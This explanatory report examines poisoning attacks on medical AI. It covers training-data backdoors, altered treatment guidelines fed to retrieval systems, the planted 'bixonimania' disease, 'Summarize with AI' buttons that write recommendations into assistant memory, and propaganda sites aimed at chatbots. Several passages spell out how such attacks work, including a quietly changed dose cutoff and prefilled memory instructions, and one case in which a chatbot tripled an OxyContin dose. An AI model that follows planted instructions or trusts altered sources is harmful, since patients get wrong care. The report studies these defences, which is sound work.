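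A preference between two companies is also easier to plant than a false medical fact. Few web pages state that one of two vaccine makers is better, so little in the clean text contradicts the planted claim. A false claim that a common vaccine is dangerous competes with many accurate pages about that vaccine. Planting the false claim is like changing the weight of the fitness score in the clinic example, because every genuine record also influences that weight. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on false medical answers without a trigger, the effect grew with the share of false examples, which is consistent with this explanation.

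The relevant measure may be the poisoned share of text about one subject, not of the whole corpus. If 10,000 documents discuss a common drug and 100 discuss a rare one, adding 250 false articles to each group would make them 2.4% of the first and 71% of the second. A maker of a little-known drug would then have a much easier task than someone attacking a widely used vaccine. Graf and colleagues make a related point that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in languages with less of it online.

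*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text varies with its size and with how far training has progressed. However, the paper's scaling results measure the damage that gibberish or text in another language does to performance on clean text. They don't cover backdoors or false beliefs about a particular drug.

A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on the same number of false articles about a drug. In one set of runs, the amount of accurate text about the drug would grow in proportion to model size, and in the other it would stay fixed. If the models repeated the false claims less often only when the accurate text grew, the balance of evidence about the drug would matter more than the size of the corpus.

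### Eight hospital scenarios

Abtahi and colleagues apply the fixed-number result to healthcare. They argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical system regardless of how much data it was trained on. They construct eight hypothetical attacks, mostly by insiders with routine access to data. The last column of the table gives their confidence in each scenario.

| Scenario | Poisoned data | Confidence |
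|---|---|---|
| An image model misses pneumonia in some groups of patients | 250–300 of a million images | Medium |
| A clinical language model favours certain drugs | 100–200 of 1,000–5,000 feedback examples | Medium |
| A scheduling agent favours certain providers | Fake feedback | Medium |
| A shared model misclassifies rare cancers | Updates from one of 20–50 hospitals | Medium |
| Actors pose as patients and give scripted histories | 200–500 people over 12–18 months | Low |
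| A transplant model favours certain centres | 500–1,000 of more than 100,000 records | Low |
| A crisis triage model gives some groups lower priority | 300–500 past records | Low |
| A supplier's model carries a backdoor into many hospitals | 1,000–2,000 training samples | Medium |

The evidence behind these scenarios is weaker than the general claim suggests. In a table of attack success rates, Abtahi and colleagues list language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, the range Souly tested, but cite an earlier paper on poisoned instructions. For vision transformers, a type of image model introduced in 2020, they cite a paper from 2018. They also attribute the fixed number of poisoned samples to models going through the same data three to five times, so that 250 samples provide 750 to 1,250 exposures. But in Souly's fine-tuning experiments, the models processed each example only once.

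The pneumonia scenario has a more basic problem: its trigger is membership of a group that already appears in the clean data. Suppose 100,000 of the million images come from that group, and 5,000 of those show pneumonia. If an insider adds 250 pneumonia images labeled "healthy", about 95% of the group's pneumonia images still have the correct label. A model trained on this data should become slightly less confident about pneumonia in that group, but it should not start missing most cases. A rare mark on the image would be a more effective trigger, but the attacker would have to add it to each new patient's scan.

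The transplant scenario has no clear trigger either. False records would have to outweigh genuine ones about similar patients, so their share of the data matters, as it does for the clinic's threshold. Altering 1% of the records might still change which of two almost equally ranked patients gets an organ. That would be a harm, but the experiments with 250 documents provide no evidence that it would happen.

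The false-feedback scenario is closer to what researchers have tested, because 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hospitals may also fine-tune models on small datasets, where 100 false examples would be a substantial share. But the scenario uses people's ratings of answers, while Souly's team supplied the poisoned answers directly.

The most unusual threat that Abtahi and colleagues imagine is an attacker who pays actors $100 to $400 each, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total, to describe heart symptoms to doctors using a chosen phrase. AI scribes would record the visits, and the hospital would later train other models on the notes. Because the actors are healthy, doctors could correctly record that they found no heart disease, and a model might then learn that the symptoms are harmless when the phrase is present. But the attack would harm only real heart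 patients who happen to use the phrase, so a rare phrase would affect few people. If many heart patients use it, the model will learn from their records that the symptoms can be dangerous.

Insiders may also be easier to detect than the percentages imply. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hospital that contributes 20,000 records to a collection of a million, 250 of them poisoned. That is 0.025% of the collection but about 1 in 80 of the hospital's own records. An auditor who checked 200 of that hospital's records at random would have a 92% chance of drawing at least one poisoned record, but would still have to recognise it.

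A backdoor in a supplier's model could affect the most patients, since Abtahi and colleagues imagine 50 to 200 institutions using the same model. It would have to survive the supplier's later training and then each hospital's fine-tuning. The 1,000 to 2,000 samples in their scenario are more than Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish, but Hu and colleagues had almost no success with 2,500 documents once the poisoned model was trained further on clean data. An employee of the supplier could poison the last stage of its training, leaving only the hospitals' fine-tuning to weaken the backdoor.

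## Altered treatment guidelines given to clinical AI agents

If a model looks up a treatment guideline whenever a doctor asks a question, altering one document may be enough to make it give bad advice. The false text affects the next answer that draws on it, and the bad advice stops when someone restores the original. By comparison, Souly's team needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor through training data, and later training might have removed it.

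### From a document to a recommendation

Developers let medical AI assistants look up treatment guidelines because the guidelines keep changing after a model is trained. Looking them up also makes answers more reliable. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that made-up content in answers to guideline questions fell from 42% to 4% when models could retrieve the guidelines, as judged by another model. An assistant described in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) draws on about 300 guidelines from NICE, which issues national treatment guidelines in England.

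In a typical system, software splits the guidelines into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its subject. It also turns the doctor's question into a list of numbers, finds the passages whose lists are most similar, and gives those passages to the language model along with the question.

The invented clinic gives patients a blood thinner after the operation. Its guideline sets the dose at 10 mg a day, or 5 mg if the patient's kidney function is below 30 on a scale where about 100 is normal. In this simplified example, each list has only two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns drug doses and the second for how much it concerns wound care. A question about the dose is (0.9, 0.1), the dosing passage is (0.8, 0.2) and a passage about dressings is (0.1, 0.9). The software multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The dosing passage scores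 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the dressings passage scores 0.18, so the software gives the model the dosing passage.

Now someone changes "below 30" to "below 15". The passage is still about drug doses, so the numbers that represent it hardly change and the software retrieves it as before. A doctor asks about a patient whose kidney function is 22. Since 22 is above the new cutoff, the model recommends 10 mg, twice the correct dose. An engineer who inspected the model would find nothing wrong with it, because only the passage was changed.

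### Telling a real guideline from an altered one

Some clinical agents also choose which sources to trust. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models make that choice in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

The researchers wrote 500 cases set in emergency departments and hospital wards, covering 12 medical fields. For each case, they paired an excerpt from a real guideline with a copy that contained one of ten kinds of alteration. They asked 21 models, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, to pick the more trustworthy excerpt. Over 10,500 choices, the models picked the real one 59.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, scored 78.2%, and the worst, Mixtral-8×7B, scored 44%.

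The table shows how often the models chose the altered version. A contraindication is a reason not to give a treatment to a particular patient.

| Alteration | Altered version chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Contraindication violated | 54.9% |
| Dosing error | 54.2% |
| Wrong group of patients | 49.9% |
| False sign of authority added | 47.4% |
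| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Instruction to the model inserted | 43.8% |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
| Marked as an outdated version | 11.9% |

The models did worst on the changes most likely to hurt a patient. One likely reason is that an old date is visible in the text, but nothing there shows that a warning has been deleted. GPT-4.1 avoided 98% of the outdated versions and 92.5% of the invented citations, but it did no better than other models when the alteration changed the guideline's meaning. Even DeepSeek Reasoner chose correctly less than half the time when a warning was missing or a dose was wrong.

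The exact percentages in the table are less certain than they look, because the counts behind them add up to 12,002 choices and the experiment had only 10,500. Those counts also imply that the models chose the altered version 46.8% of the time instead of 40.6%. Some choices may have been counted under more than one alteration.

The order of the excerpts affected the models' choices more than their content did. The models chose the first excerpt 72.7% of the time, and GPT-4o-Mini did so 95.6% of the time. They chose the real guideline 82.3% of the time when it came first, but only 36.7% when it came second. An attacker therefore gains more by getting an altered document to the top of the search results than by disguising the alteration well.

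In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two excerpts as equivalent. In one case, a 78-year-old man taking the blood thinner apixaban had bleeding in the brain. The altered guideline named the wrong drug for reversing apixaban, an error that could be fatal, but the model called the recommendations identical. In other cases, "equivalent" was a more reasonable answer. One alteration removed a note about antibiotics and penicillin allergy from the guideline for a patient who was about to receive clot-dissolving treatment. The note had little bearing on her immediate care, so the error rates probably overstate how many patients would get the wrong treatment.

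The models also had to choose one excerpt and could not search for more information or refuse. They never recommended a treatment, so the experiment measured how they judged sources rather than the resulting care. The test is closer to a clinic library that holds both the real and altered versions of a guideline. An attacker who overwrites the clinic's only copy leaves the model no real version to choose.

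### Poisoned images and reports

Some medical AI assistants retrieve earlier scans along with the reports doctors wrote about them. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added altered pairs of images and reports to libraries of such scans and reports, without knowing what questions users would ask. The altered pairs made up less than 1% of the entries. The false reports stayed within what a doctor might plausibly conclude, because models tend to correct or reject obvious errors.

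The effect of poisoning the library varied a great deal. On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-4o was right 67.4% of the time without a library, 89.6% with a clean one and 77.9% with a poisoned one. On another set, the figures were 24.0%, 37.8% and 36.8%, so poisoning had almost no effect.

On both sets, the poisoned library was still better than no library. A hospital that tested its assistant with and without retrieval would see an improvement and conclude the library was sound. On the first set, though, the poisoning cancelled about half the benefit.

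### When to believe a new document

If a model rejected documents that contradict what it learned in training, as a defence against false guidelines, it would also reject legitimate updates. Developers added retrieval so that new documents could correct what the model learned. If researchers discover that a drug is dangerous at its usual dose, the updated guideline will contradict the model just as a false one would.

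Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far models will follow the evidence they receive. They took 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, along with the clinical trials that answer them. Throughout both, they replaced the treatment's name with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They then put the questions to nine models.

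The models often answered that they were uncertain when they weren't shown the trials, but with the trials they mostly gave the answer that would have been correct for the original treatment, whether the text named a made-up drug or a poison instead. When the prompt urged scepticism, they answered "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, than they did for the real treatments. Neither larger model size nor extra training on medical text helped.

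One small model read trials of toasters as a treatment. After about six mentions of "toaster", its internal representation of the word was similar to its representations of real treatments. The same word scattered through unrelated medical sentences did not have this effect.

The result is less absurd than it sounds, because the questions asked what "these studies" showed. A model that reports a benefit from mustard gas may be summarising the trials accurately without recommending mustard gas. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know where a model should stop following its evidence, but they object that current models seem to have almost no limit.

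The made-up words show why that line is hard to draw. A model that has never seen "blirbex" is in the same position as one reading about a drug approved last month, so it is reasonable for it to believe the trials, but not to believe trials of a bowling ball. The models behaved much the same in both cases, though a good model would treat them differently. A false dose for a familiar drug is even harder to judge, because it contradicts the model's memory but could be a real update. Common sense can rule out the bowling ball, but it can't determine whether a kidney cutoff should be 15 or 30.

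*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) tested the same model with genuine and misleading evidence. Genuine evidence raised its accuracy on biomedical research questions from 48.1% to 69.7%. Retrieval of misleading passages lowered its accuracy on exam questions from 86.4% to 54.7%.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much poisoning it takes before a model would do better without its library. Retrieval gains 21.6 points when the evidence is good and loses 31.7 when it is poisoned, so it breaks even when the share of poisoned questions is 21.6 / (21.6 + 31.7), or about 40%. On ordinary exam questions, retrieval added only 1.3 points because the model could mostly answer them from memory, so the break-even share falls to 1.3 / (1.3 + 31.7), or about 4%.

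Few attackers would poison even 4% of a hospital's questions, so retrieval is probably worth having on average. But it could still harm patients taking the one drug an attacker has targeted.

Zhang, Zeng and Xin propose deciding case by case whether to trust the retrieved document. Their system answers each question in five ways, some with the document and some without, and a second model rates whether the document looks reliable. The system keeps the answer from memory unless it has high confidence that another is better or the second model rates the document as reliable. It scored 88.1% on the poisoned exam questions and 70.5% on the research questions, in each case slightly above both memory alone and plain retrieval. It needs almost six model calls per question, and its training included the same kinds of false passage as the test.

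InstructRAG, a simpler existing method that has the model explain how the retrieved passages relate to the question, did slightly better on both sets, scoring 91.1% and 72.2%. It was weak against false chains of reasoning, where its accuracy fell as low as 54.6%. There is therefore little reason to use the more elaborate system if altered guidelines are the only concern.

*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the model's memory, a local library and a web search. It cites an analysis in which memory and retrieved documents conflicted in 19.2% of cases. Memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the documents in 52.6%, so always trusting one or the other would give the right answer only about half the time. In the paper's system, when memory and the library agree, a web result can override them only if it comes from a credible source, addresses the disagreement directly, supports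 its conclusion explicitly and explains why the other answer is less appropriate.

At the invented clinic, a model that had learned the cutoff of 30 in training and found the same number on the web would have two sources that contradicted the altered guideline. If the blood thinner were new, the model would have learned nothing about it in training and would have only the web and the library, which would disagree. Wang and colleagues tested their system on ten public question sets but not against deliberate tampering.

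### Four checks on the altered dose

The clinic could also check the guideline and the prescription without relying on the model's judgment. The table compares the altered kidney cutoff with a cruder change that raises the daily dose from 10 mg to 100 mg.

| Check | Dose raised to 100 mg | Kidney cutoff lowered to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Caught if changed after signing | Caught if changed after signing |
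| Second guideline | Caught if independent | Caught if independent |
| Limit of 10 mg a day | Caught | Missed |
| Pharmacist | Almost certainly caught | Caught if the pharmacist checks kidney function |

A digital signature is a code that a publisher calculates from a document with a secret key. Anyone can verify it, and changing a single digit in the document makes the verification fail. But the model reads passages that software has cut from the document, so the clinic also has to protect those copies. A signature can't help if someone at the publisher altered the text before signing it. It also doesn't show that the advice is good. A sponsor could sign something like Purdue's pain alert, which deliberately departed from the CDC guideline.

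Comparing the text with a second guideline would show that one has a cutoff of 30 and the other 15, unless both came from the same altered source. It would also flag every legitimate difference between a local guideline and a national one, and a person would have to separate these from the alterations.

The dose limit misses the altered cutoff because 10 mg is a normal dose for most patients. A limit that accounted for the patient's kidney function would catch it, unless the clinic took that limit from the altered guideline. The pharmacist may recognise that 10 mg is too much for this patient, but will get the wrong answer if they look it up in the same library.

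Experiments with doctors suggest that human review helps but can't be the only safeguard. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on difficult cases. Those who received simple recommendations corrected many of the errors, though far from all. They chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, while always following the advice would have led them to it 31.8% of the time.

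Deliberate errors may be harder to resist. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI could consult ChatGPT about invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT output contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a preprint in which 225 physicians made harmful decisions 49.4% of the time when the AI's advice steered them towards harm, and 2.0% of the time when it didn't. Only two noticed the manipulation. None of these experiments tested pharmacists, whose job includes looking for such errors.

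### Who can change the library

Outsiders can't edit a hospital's guideline library, which makes this attack much harder than posting comments on public web pages. But staff and contractors maintain the library, and a vendor may supply its contents to many hospitals at once. The NICE assistant's developers designed it so that a hospital can easily replace the national guidelines with its own. This is useful, but it also lets whoever controls the replacement determine the advice. Some assistants also search the open web, where anyone can publish.

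A guideline library is small enough for people to inspect. Wang and colleagues cite a count of 289 clinical practice guidelines published in 2024, fewer than one a day. A vendor could have a pharmacist read every new or changed guideline before release, which would be impossible for the billions of words in a training corpus.

There is no publicly known case of someone altering a hospital's guidelines to steer an AI system. The closest example is a security test from January 2026, in which the firm Mindgard gave invented regulatory updates to a public chatbot made by Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in a pilot programme in Utah. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the chatbot then tripled the usual dose of OxyContin. The false updates were in the conversation, not in a shared library, so they affected no other users.

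Doctronic responded by pointing to checks outside the model. In *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah system can only renew existing prescriptions from a list of 190 drugs, compares doses with external databases and refers anything unusual to a doctor. The programme also excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin. If those checks work as he described, a false guideline could change what the chatbot writes without changing what a patient receives. Mindgard had tested only the public chatbot, so its experiment can't show whether the checks work. Utah's medical licensing board later urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

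## An invented disease and planted recommendations in chatbot answers

General chatbots learn from and search the open web, where anyone can publish, whereas few outsiders can edit a hospital's guideline library. In spring 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, planted a fake disease called bixonimania on the web. It supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Within weeks, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were describing it as real.

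### Two blog posts and two fake papers

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had been teaching students where language models get their data. She wanted an example they could follow from a passing mention online to a chatbot's diagnosis. She knew that developers rely on Common Crawl and expected universities and named researchers to count as good sources, so she invented both.

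Her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium on March 15, 2024, according to Fanpage.it's *Il caso della bixonimania*. Two papers followed on Preprints.org, where researchers post work before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on April 26, claimed that the disease affected about 1 in 90,000 people and that software could detect it with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on May 6, described a trial in which four weeks of blue light made the skin around the eyes 15% darker.

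Both papers contain warnings that any reader should have noticed. The first calls its 92% accuracy impressive "as this entire paper is made up" and marks one of its own references as fictional. The second reports recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". Both acknowledge funding from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, and the first also thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser".

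A doctor would have found more errors in the papers. "Mania" is a psychiatric term that nobody would use for an eye condition. The second paper reports results for skin types Q and Z, but the scale it cites runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red.

### What the chatbots answered

On April 13, 2024, Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026). Gemini attributed the condition to excessive blue light and recommended seeing an eye doctor. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the disease. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that one chatbot repeated the figure of 1 in 90,000.

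Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses, so a patient who accepted the first suggestion would not have heard of it. These are individual answers, so they show that the chatbots could repeat the claim but not how often they did.

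### Training data, live search or a guess

The experiment with a fabricated disease doesn't establish that the chatbots' false answers came from their training data. A chatbot could have learned about the disease in training, found it by searching the web, or made up an answer to fit the question. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless calls the false answers a direct consequence of the training data.

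Copilot's answer came 29 days after the blog posts and 13 days before the first paper was online, so the papers can't have caused it. Training on the blog posts probably didn't cause it either, because developers usually take months to collect text, train a model and release it. Copilot could search the web, so it may have found the posts that way, or it may have generated the answer from the question alone. Asking what bixonimania is implies that it exists, and "relatively rare" is a plausible description of any unfamiliar disease.

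A chatbot answering questions about symptoms would hardly invent the same disease name by chance. The figure of 1 in 90,000 also matches the first paper too closely to be a coincidence. In these cases the planted text must have reached the chatbots, through either training or search. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both Common Crawl and the chatbots' access to live information.

The small number of documents makes search a more likely source but doesn't rule out training data. The team published only two posts and two papers, while Souly's team needed about 250 documents to plant a backdoor. However, producing gibberish in response to a backdoor is different from repeating the name of a disease, and an invented disease has no accurate pages to contradict it. A model might learn the name from very few documents if they all agree.

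Researchers could separate the explanations with three tests:

| Test | Learned in training | Found by search | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off search and ask again | The claim remains | The claim disappears | The claim remains |
| Ask about another invented disease that nobody has published | No claim | No claim | A similar claim |
| Change 1 in 90,000 to another figure on the live page | The old figure | The new figure | No consistent figure |

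The second test matters most for questions that name the disease. Suppose a chatbot treats bixonimania as real in 60 out of 100 attempts, and does the same for an invented disease that was never published in 45 out of 100. Publishing the papers would then explain only 15 of the 60 false answers. The third test can take a while, because a search engine may keep using an old copy of the page.

Testing models whose training data ended before March 2024 would also help. If such a model gave the disease's name when told only the symptoms, it must have found the name by search.

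### A citation in a medical journal

The planted papers also misled doctors. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in northern India. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in the journal *Cureus* in November 2024, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light.

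The invented disease seemed to explain the study's own finding that patients with severe dark circles spent an average of 6.6 hours a day in front of screens, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. An author or reviewer is less likely to check a reference that supports a plausible conclusion. However, this reference described pink eyelids, while the patients' skin was mostly brown.

*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the editors lost confidence in the article because it had three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease. The three doctors disagree with the decision.

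The notice doesn't explain how the reference got into the article. A language model may have suggested it, though there is no evidence of that. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of help from a language model. Its researchers had earlier found thousands of suspected fabricated references in published papers, including 18 of the 30 in an article on urinary surgery. Unlike the papers cited in those references, the bixonimania papers did exist, so software that only checks whether a cited paper is real would have accepted them, and somebody had to read the paper to find the problem.

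Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more confident about the disease, because a peer-reviewed journal had named it. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have compared their answers from before and after the article.

### The ethics of the test

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that her team had consulted doctors and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. Fanpage.it reports that the academic network that hosted the papers knew about the test. Preprints.org nevertheless withdrew the second paper on April 10, 2026. Its notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), refers to fabricated content that "does not represent valid scientific research".

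The strongest argument for the test is that it couldn't have worked if it had been announced. Chatbot developers would have filtered out the disease's name, and everyone would have learned only that developers could block one word. The team also chose a mild condition and a claim that no attentive reader would believe.

The people who asked chatbots about sore eyes had not agreed to take part in the experiment. According to the first paper, doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and most patients recover after two weeks with blue-light glasses. Someone with an infection might have bought the glasses and waited. There is no report of that happening, and it was less likely because the chatbots tended to suggest conjunctivitis first.

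The experiment's length is harder to defend than its idea. The team had its main answer by May 2024, yet the second paper stayed up without a withdrawal notice for 23 months. If the team had taken both papers down that summer, Banchhor and colleagues might never have cited one. Leaving them up showed that doctors could make the same mistake as chatbots, but three doctors lost a publication and other scientists had more time to copy the error.

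### Why the answers changed

In spring 2026, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described it to reporters from *Nature* as probably made up or a fringe idea, according to Straight Arrow News. After *Nature* exposed the experiment in April, other chatbots seemed to start identifying the disease as fake. OpenAI responded that its current models give safer and more accurate health information, and Google said the false answers came from older models, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*.

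Newer models may well be better, and ChatGPT's doubts before the hoax was exposed are some evidence of this. The later improvement is much weaker evidence, because a chatbot that searches for bixonimania now finds news reports about the hoax and a Wikipedia article that begins by calling the disease fake. It can give the right answer without having become any better at recognising false research. To measure that, researchers would have to invent another disease, which would raise the same ethical problem. They could avoid most of it by putting the fake paper into a test prompt instead of publishing it.

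### False claims in clinical language

Mahmud Omar's team at Mount Sinai, which also ran the experiments with advertisements and altered guidelines, used that safer method on a large scale. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and summarised in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the team gave language models false medical claims and recorded whether the models accepted them. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, it tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts based on hospital discharge notes, invented patient cases and social media posts. The models had to spot the misinformation and, in a separate task, identify faulty reasoning.

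The models accepted 46% of the false claims in clinical notes and 9% of those in casual social media posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, as saying that current systems can treat "confident medical language as true by default". This may partly explain why the bixonimania papers worked. They had abstracts, p-values and reference lists, and the jokes took up only a few lines.

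The difference between 46% and 9% probably isn't all due to tone. Health myths that circulate on social media have often been debunked on other websites, and the models may have learned those corrections, but no website has debunked an instruction invented for one patient's discharge note. The note also contains many true statements about the patient, which make the false one seem more plausible. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would need to write the same claim as a doctor's note and as a forum post, then compare the results.

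The study also resembles live search more than training, because the models received the false claim along with the question. It doesn't show that clinical wording makes a claim more likely to survive data filters or change what a model retains from training. Still, a chatbot that searches the web draws mostly on text by strangers, who can also use clinical wording.

HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a remedy suggested by Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko. Developers would fine-tune a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. The model should then associate such claims with that instruction, and reject them when instructed to be helpful. This remains a proposal, and it is risky if the association doesn't form as intended.

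### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Osmanovic Thunström had nothing to sell, but her papers claimed that blue-light glasses cured most patients, so a maker of such glasses could have gained from them. She has warned that others could use the same method commercially, To Vima reports.

Companies have already found a more direct method, which is to plant recommendations in an AI assistant's memory. Many assistants have a memory that stores facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. Microsoft (2026) found websites that use "Summarize with AI" buttons to write to this memory. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

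Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. The request changes a note that the assistant keeps about one user. This isn't data poisoning as defined earlier, because nobody trains a model on the text.

Suppose the invented clinic puts such a button on its article about the operation. A patient clicks it and gets a fair summary, but the assistant also records the clinic as an authority on this kind of surgery. Three weeks later the patient asks whether to have the operation or try physiotherapy first. The assistant gives extra weight to the clinic's articles, and the patient has no reason to connect the answer with the button.

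Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 real businesses in 14 industries. Several requests promoted health advice or financial services. One health service wanted assistants to remember it as a source of expertise. The most aggressive examples, including one from a company that sells security products, put whole passages of advertising into the assistants' memory.

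These numbers probably understate how common the practice is, because most buttons never appear in an email. Free tools let website owners add a button without writing any code. Microsoft counted only attempts, and didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. The effect differs between assistants, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. Microsoft sells both an assistant and the software that detects these links, so it has reasons to stress the threat and to praise its own defences.

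Researchers could fill this gap by repeating Omar's advertising experiment with an entry in the chatbot's memory in place of the advertisement. The advertisements had to appear just before each question, whereas a stored entry may influence hundreds of questions over several months, or may be too old or too general to affect the answers. Without such a test, Microsoft's report is good evidence that companies want to influence medical advice this way, but offers little evidence that they can.

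A trusted site can contain false claims even if its owner is honest. Microsoft points out that many of the websites also have comment sections. If an assistant treats everything on a clinic's site as reliable, it may accept a false claim that a visitor posted under an article.

### A propaganda network and a protest

Political groups have also published text that may be meant for chatbots. The best-known case is the Pravda network, made up of many websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, and in early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites' real purpose might be to influence AI models.

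Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found that about a third of their answers repeated false claims the network had spread. That August, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported much lower figures in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their small test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed.

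The choice of questions explains part of the difference. NewsGuard started from false claims that it knew the network had published, and worded some questions to invite a false answer. Its result shows how chatbots handle the worst cases, but is little guide to how often an ordinary user would meet them. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots mostly cited these sites where reliable sources had written little, known as a data void. If they are right, the shortage of reliable sources matters more than how much the network publishes.

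Bixonimania was a perfect data void because every page about it was false. Rare diseases, new supplements and little-known clinics are close to being data voids. A company selling an obscure supplement therefore has far fewer pages to compete with than a propagandist who wants to change chatbots' answers about a war.

Other people publish false text because they object to AI itself. Poison Foundation, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to the programs that collect training data. Its supporters would be satisfied with making a model worse, which is easier than making it give a particular answer, as a drug company would want. But they face the same filters, and recruiting in public helps developers find the material to exclude. It is unknown whether the campaign has damaged any commercial model.

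The protesters have a real complaint about companies that take text without permission, but they can't control who uses the damaged model. If false material about medicines got into the training data, it would harm a patient asking about a dose before it harmed the developer.

### Three routes compared

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer through training, live search or stored memory. These routes differ in ways that determine who would choose each one and who can repair the damage.

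| | Training data | Live search | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the false answer | Potentially everyone who uses the model | People whose questions lead to the page | One user |
| How soon it can start | Usually months, after a new model is trained and released | Once the search engine has listed the page | The next conversation |
| How long it lasts | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | While the page remains available and ranks well | Until someone deletes the entry |
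| Who can correct it | The developer | The site's owner, the search engine, or anyone who publishes a better page | The user or the assistant's maker |

Planting a recommendation through search suits an attacker who wants quick results and can accept losing them. A seller could publish a page for a product launch and lose its influence a week later, when a newspaper article outranks it. Planting one in training data suits an attacker who can wait, though they can't choose when a developer collects the text or check in advance whether it will survive. Planting one in a chatbot's memory reaches the fewest people per action, but those people are valuable to the attacker because someone who clicks a button on a clinic's article about surgery is probably thinking about surgery.

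The three corrections also differ in difficulty. A user can delete a suspicious entry from the assistant's settings in a minute if they know it is there, but Microsoft points out that many wouldn't know where to look. A false search result is easier to notice because chatbots often show their sources, and outsiders can correct it without the chatbot company's help, as journalists seem to have done by writing about bixonimania. A false claim that a model learned in training comes with no source, and retraining may correct only the direct answers, as it did in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment.

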